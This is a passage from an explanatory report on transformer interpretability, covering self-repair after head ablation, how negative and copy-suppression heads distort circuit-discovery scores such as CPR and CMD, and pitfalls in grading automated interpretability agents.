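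Choosing the most responsive neuron on each token makes the response look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out. The responsive neurons also differed between prompts. No neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so these neurons seem much more specialised than head 10.7.

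### Repair through normalisation

Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation, without any head or MLP changing its output. The normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head can shorten the stream and so reduce S, which makes all the remaining contributions larger.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of the effect for a head that no attention or MLP layer follows. If S′ is the new value, then:

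change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

The same formula works for a logit difference. Suppose the difference is 3.56, a head contributes 0.1 of it, and zeroing the head's output makes S/S′ equal to 1.05. The larger scale adds 0.05 × 3.56, or about 0.18, while losing the head subtracts 1.05 × 0.1, or about 0.11. The logit difference therefore rises by about 0.07, even though the head had been increasing it. With these numbers, any head that contributes less than about 0.17 would look harmful under zero ablation.

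Zeroing a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M often raised the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. Pythia runs the attention and MLP in each layer in parallel, so no attention head or MLP comes after this one, and only normalisation could have caused the increase.

Zero ablation tends to affect S most, but other ablation methods affect it too. On the tokens where another head in the same model helped most, S fell in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. A likely reason is that the output of a head that strongly promotes a token points in much the same direction as the outputs of the other components that promote it, so removing the head shortens their sum.

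Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. They also describe this as up to 30% of self-repair, but that is a different quantity because self-repair is usually smaller than the direct effect. The raw percentages were often extreme, so they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and the figure depends on that choice. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

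### Less repair in larger Pythia models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these mechanisms on the indirect-object task. They zero the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the result as follows:

drop in logit difference = direct contribution removed − release − backup response − normalisation

*Release* is the amount by which copy-suppression heads ease their suppression. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs.

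In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by 0.41. Removing ten retrieval heads reduced this suppression by 0.32, and the backup response added 0.51. Total repair was 0.97, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. Excluding normalisation, the reduction in suppression makes up 39% of the repair, the same as the negative heads' share in GPT-2 small. That match is probably a coincidence, because the share depends on how many heads are removed. When twenty or more were removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression.

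Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the normal run, as a share of the logit difference | 25% | 5% |
| Share of the 0.5 offset by release | about 73% | just over 10% |
| Total repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Final change in logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

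After the heads were removed, the small model did slightly better at the task than before, while the large one lost most of what those heads had contributed. The large model's copy-suppression heads had been suppressing less to begin with, so reducing their suppression could recover less. Its other attention heads also compensated less. In a separate test with a larger deficit, these other heads made up for about 80% of the deficit left after suppression fell in the 410M model, but only about 9% in the 12B model.

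Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves. They applied the logit lens after each layer and found that the four smaller models favoured the correct name more strongly partway through than at the output, while the 6.9B and 12B models favoured it most strongly at the output. During training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of the overshoot. This fits the idea that suppression develops to correct the overshoot, but the researchers did not test this by changing either one.

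Compensation can also occur when heads are damaged rather than removed. Storing the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The compression settings were deliberately poor, so the experiment does not show how ordinary compression affects a model.

The evidence that larger models repair less is so far strongest for this one retrieval task and doesn't establish a general trend. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, though that experiment removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall.

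### Purpose or by-product

Head 10.7 lowers the loss on ordinary text by correcting copied predictions, and it corrects less when there is less to correct. This mechanism also explains why it compensates when other heads are removed, even if no ablation ever occurred during training. The terms "self-repair" and "backup" can therefore mislead, because they suggest that the model has spare parts in case something breaks.

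Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ, from its normal value of 1 through 0 to −1, where it favoured the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct answer:

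support from a component = baseline + γ × λ

Ahmad and colleagues use *counterweight* for a component with a negative γ, which supports the answer less when the main signal is stronger. If a component switched on only after the signal failed, its response should stay flat and then rise, whereas a component that always responds in proportion to the signal should give a straight line.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

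This is good evidence that much compensation is a continuous response already present in the normal run, but weaker evidence that every compensating component was suppressing the answer beforehand. A backup head that adds 0.1 in the normal run and 0.8 when the name movers are removed would also have a negative slope, though it never opposed the correct name. In the larger models, the researchers also chose components because they write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads. Changing one or two neurons probably alters the length of the residual stream much less than removing a head does.

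Backup heads may also contribute when no head has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text. They suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that an earlier head that performs it also writes a signal that makes later heads contribute less. On this account, ablating the earlier head removes both its contribution and the signal, so the later heads contribute more. This is part of their *iterative inference* hypothesis, in which each layer improves a provisional prediction.

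In support of this, they found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input. But they report informally that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to be backed up, so the idea can't describe every head.

Ablation can also push a model into states that ordinary text would never produce, and some apparent repair may be a side effect of this. The normalisation effect is a clear example. But not all compensation is a generic reaction to disturbance. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the change.

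Models can develop self-repair without dropout, although dropout is the main explanation proposed for why self-repair would be useful during training. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small learned to cope with missing heads because it was trained with dropout. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, and Pythia models, also trained without it, show self-repair too. Dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

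McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which favors models that work without it. They call this "natural dropout" and have not tested it. Training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, would at least show how much ordinary dropout contributes to compensation.

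## How negative heads distort circuit discovery and evaluation

Compensation makes it hard to judge a single head by removing it, and negative heads also make it hard to judge a whole circuit. Suppose a model's positive heads add 5 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 1.5, so the model scores 3.5. A circuit with all the positive heads and none of the negative ones scores 5, or 143% of the model's score. Researchers who rank circuits by task performance would prefer this circuit to an accurate one that includes the negative heads.

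The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small shows the same effect. The full 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Without its two negative heads, the circuit exceeds the model's logit difference by 0.51, reaching 114% of it. The two gaps are nearly equal, so distance from the model barely distinguishes the two circuits here either.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

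Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference when mean ablation has switched off everything else. K is a set of heads from the circuit, and v is a single head in it. The criteria use these quantities:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for K = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

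A circuit is *faithful* if the first quantity is small. It is *complete* if the second is small for every possible K, so the circuit and the model respond similarly to the same damage. It is *minimal* if, for every head v, at least one K makes the third quantity large, so the circuit contains no unnecessary heads.

The minimality score is an absolute value, so a head that hurts the task can pass the test. With head 11.10 already removed, head 10.7 scores 0.94, or 26% of the model's logit difference. None of the three name movers scores above 0.36, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because Wang and colleagues removed a different set of other heads (K) before testing each one.

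### A simpler circuit that looks more faithful

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit from the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and excludes the negative and backup heads. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

The likely reason is that its omissions cancel, since leaving out negative heads raises the score and leaving out helpful heads lowers it. In the opening example, suppose the 5 comes from two heads, with A contributing 3.5 and B contributing 1.5. A circuit that contains only A scores 3.5, the same as the model, though it omits B and the negative heads. The same could happen in Pythia-410M, where removing the writers and cancellers together left the average score on one family of rules unchanged.

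The completeness test can expose such a circuit, but only if the output of the missing heads depends on the heads that K removes. If the negative heads always subtract 1.5, the model without A scores 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The circuit without A also scores 0, so it passes the test. If the negative heads instead subtract 30% of whatever the positive heads add, the model without A scores 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, while the circuit still scores 0.

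In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers makes the negative heads suppress less and the backup heads contribute more, so the model's score falls by only 5%. The naive circuit contains neither group, so it can't recover this way. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both, the model kept a much higher score than the naive circuit did.

They report that the full circuit's gaps on these tests were small, but their other figures leave some doubt about the gap for the name movers. Without those heads, the full circuit scores 2.11, while a 5% drop would leave the model at about 3.4. However, the table that lists the 2.11 score gives the intact circuit 2.62, not 3.10, so its figures may come from a different run.

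A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a greedy search for damaging subsets. At each step, the search sampled ten heads from the full circuit, found the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most, and added it to the subset K. After ten runs, they kept the subsets with the largest incompleteness. The highest incompleteness was 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, and the naive circuit had similarly large values.

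So only the easier tests separate the two circuits. Under the greedy search, adding the negative and backup heads brought no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues list four damaging sets of heads. Three contain head 10.7, and two of those also contain 11.10. But each set mixes heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

### Signed and absolute rankings

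Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so automated methods instead score every edge in the model and keep the highest-scoring ones. A common method is *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write as:

score of the edge from i to j = (a − a′) · (gradient of z with respect to the input of j)

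Here, a is component i's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on a *counterfactual* prompt with some detail changed, and z is the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference. The score estimates how much z would fall if the edge carried a′ instead of a. It is positive for an edge that supports the answer and negative for one that opposes it.

Whether a circuit includes negative heads depends on whether the researcher ranks these scores by signed or absolute value. Suppose five edges contribute 3, 2, 0.3, −0.1 and −1.5, for a total of 3.7, and the circuit can keep only three. Ranking by signed value keeps 3, 2 and 0.3, so the circuit scores 5.3, or 143% of the full model's total. Ranking by absolute value keeps −1.5 instead of 0.3, which lowers the circuit's score to 3.5, or 95%.

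*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that uses a mixed rule. Nikankin and colleagues fill a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and the rest with those that have the largest absolute scores. Because an edge's sign can vary between samples of the same task, they also recompute the scores on resampled data and discard edges whose sign is unstable.

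Other methods start from the whole model and remove edges. The best known is Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) formulates this approach generally as removing as many edges as possible while the loss rises by no more than a set tolerance.

This limit applies only to increases in the loss. If the loss measures performance on the task, removing a negative head lowers the loss, so the head always qualifies for removal. If the loss is the KL divergence from the full model's output, it is zero for the intact model, so any change in the output raises it, including one caused by removing a negative head.

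The KL penalty for dropping negative heads can be small, though. If Mary and John were the only options, a model with a logit difference of 3.5 would give Mary a probability of 97%, and a circuit with a difference of 5 would give her 99.3%. The KL divergence would be about 0.02, compared with 0.05 for a circuit whose logit difference was too low by the same amount, at 2. The penalty is larger when the model is less certain. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of about 49% over the whole vocabulary, and raising that name's logit by 1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.12.

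Haider and colleagues compare several methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | 3.62 | 0.17 | 95.2% |
| Haider and colleagues' node pruning | 5.01 | 0.47 | 95.8% |
| DiscoGP | 8.75 | 6.69 | 93.1% |

They mark a higher logit difference as better, so DiscoGP ranks first in that column. But its logit difference of 8.75 is about two and a half times what Wang and colleagues measured for the whole model on similar sentences, and its output is the furthest from the model's. Part of this may come from zero ablation, which only DiscoGP uses. The three circuits have nearly the same accuracy.

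Haider and colleagues' own method combines a KL term with a reward for separating the two names, up to a fixed margin. The resulting circuit's logit difference is also well above 3.56, as we would expect if it lacked some of the negative heads, though other omissions could have the same result. In Llama 3.2 1B, their pruning kept a group of late heads they call "S-Promoters". If these heads raise the repeated name's logit, as the label suggests, the method can retain heads that oppose the correct answer.

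Sorting by absolute value doesn't help if a method underestimates a head's effect. Because the effects of heads 10.7 and 11.10 overlap in the isolated circuit, a method that tests one component at a time could rank both low. Edin and colleagues describe a similar problem inside a single head. If two positions carry the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts weight to the other, so the output hardly changes. Their method, GIM, adjusts the gradients to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together.

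### The benchmark's two metrics

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that improve performance on a task, while others wanted to find every component with a measurable effect, good or bad. In many studies, researchers searched with one goal and evaluated the result with a metric suited to the other.

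The benchmark starts from a ratio:

f = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the model − score with everything ablated)

The score is a logit difference, so f is 0 for a circuit that recovers nothing and 1 for one that matches the model. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Plotting f against size gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues calculate two numbers:

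- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and there is no upper limit.
- The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

If a method's circuits achieved 143% of the model's score at every size, its CPR would be 1.43 and its CMD 0.43. A method whose circuits always matched the model's score would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Because a higher CPR and a lower CMD are better, CPR favours the method that leaves out the negative heads, while CMD favours the one that includes them.

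The table gives results for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Most come from Arad and colleagues' 2025 competition report.

| Method | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP with counterfactual prompts | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, which averages gradients over several steps | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 |
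| Edge activation patching, which tests each edge by replacing it | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Hybrid ensemble, which averages four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |

The two columns can't come from the same circuits. If the circuits from EAP-IG-inputs averaged 185% of the model's score, their average distance from the model would be at least 0.85, not 0.03. Edin and colleagues explain that CMD uses the absolute values of the edge scores, while CPR keeps their signs. The same edge scores therefore produce circuits that nearly match the model when ranked by absolute value and far exceed it when ranked with their signs.

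An average of 185% is also well above the 114% that Wang and colleagues' circuit reached without its two negative heads. The experiments differ in their ablations and units, but the size of the gap suggests that signed ranking discards many harmful edges besides those of heads 10.7 and 11.10. Larger models also have harmful edges. On the same task, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 in Gemma 2 2B, and 2.08 and 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. These scores don't show whether the harmful edges belong to copy-suppression heads.

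### How far to trust the scores

Both metrics depend mostly on large circuits, because Mueller and colleagues weight each circuit by the range of sizes it represents. With their choice of sizes, circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer get only about 7% of the total weight, so a method whose small circuits recovered nothing would add only about 0.07 to its CMD. Small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand, so a CMD of 0.03 is weaker evidence of a good explanation than it seems.

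EAP's CMD also depends on the ablation method. It is 0.03 when EAP scores edges with counterfactual prompts and 0.29 when it uses averages. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual prompts to do better because the benchmark tests the finished circuits with the same kind of ablation. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2024) for the point that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to account for why the model prefers the correct name to that random name, rather than why it produces the correct name at all.

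The benchmark's counterfactual for this task keeps both names in the opening clause and replaces only the second mention of the subject. For example, if the original sentence opens with Nick and John and then has Nick offer someone a nail, the counterfactual has Bob offer it instead. A negative head outside the circuit therefore still runs, but on a sentence where neither opening name is the obvious answer. It may lower both names' logits about equally, which would not affect the logit difference.

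Newer methods improve mainly on CPR. Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM and 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs across 11 combinations of model and task. The two methods have similar CMD. They suggest that GIM may be better at telling positive edges from negative ones. CMD doesn't measure this, because ranking edges by absolute value ignores their sign. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, another modified gradient method, ranked first on CMD for three of the benchmark's tasks with Llama 3.1 and second for the other two.

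Good results on one task don't always carry over to another. Nikankin and colleagues' entry has a CMD of 0.01 for Llama 3.1 on the indirect-object task but 0.45 on simple multiple-choice questions, where EAP scores 0.09. The baseline CPR values in Arad and colleagues' tables are identical to those Edin and colleagues give for the public test set, although the competition used a private one. Small differences between the baselines and the entries may therefore come from different test sentences.

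Neither metric tests completeness, so Mueller and colleagues trained a separate model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task and checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EAP-IG-activations, a close relative of EAP-IG-inputs, scored 0.81. Edge activation patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random edges, even though it measures each edge's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples may have lowered its score, and point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

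### What a circuit should explain

Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid. CPR suits someone who wants to know which components encourage a behaviour, while CMD suits someone who wants the full algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable.

One can reasonably argue for explaining only how the model succeeds. GPT-2 small finds the name "Mary" using heads that detect the repeated name and copy the other one. Head 10.7 suppresses copied words in all kinds of text, so it could be seen as a general correction that is also active here, rather than as part of the method for this task. Leaving it out also makes the circuit smaller and easier to understand.

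A circuit chosen this way can do something the model doesn't do. CPR has no upper limit, so a method can keep improving its score by moving further from the model's behavior. Haider and colleagues raise a related concern that, under zero and mean ablation, pruning may find a new solution to the task instead of the one the model normally uses. A circuit without negative heads is also more confident than the model, and removing its name movers does more damage than it would in the model, because no negative heads are there to compensate by suppressing the correct answer less.

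Excluding heads because they lower the correct answer also makes the explanation depend on which answer counts as correct. On the prompts that falsely attribute the iPhone to Google, the same two heads are the main support for "Apple". Someone who excluded them from the account of copying would have to add them back to explain why the model sometimes doesn't copy.

Closeness to the model is the better standard for a claim about how the model works. But the naive circuit's score came within 0.1 of the model's even though it omitted half of the heads in the full circuit, so a close average score is not enough. Errors can cancel between heads, and also between prompts, since F is an average over many prompts. Testing the circuit and the model under the same ablations catches some of these errors. Reporting the signed effect of each component would also show which heads lower the correct answer's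 score, which a single distance can't show.

### Grading automated interpreters

Similar problems arise when researchers use a published circuit as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on each component of a circuit and describes its function. A second model matched each description to one of the roles in the paper that published the circuit. The agent did fairly well on six circuits, but no better overall than a version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

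Haklay and colleagues found that some of the published labels were doubtful. Earlier work had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. They also found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses, so a matching label doesn't prove that the agent worked it out from its experiments.

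Their answer key for GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit has 18 heads in six groups. These are the original 26 heads minus the eight backup heads, so the key presumably includes the negative name movers. The 2022 label for head 10.7, "negative name mover", describes its role on one task, while later work on copy suppression explains much of what the head does on any text. An agent could match the label by recalling the phrase, but an agent that discovered copy suppression for itself would get credit only if the judge recognised that it described the same head's role.
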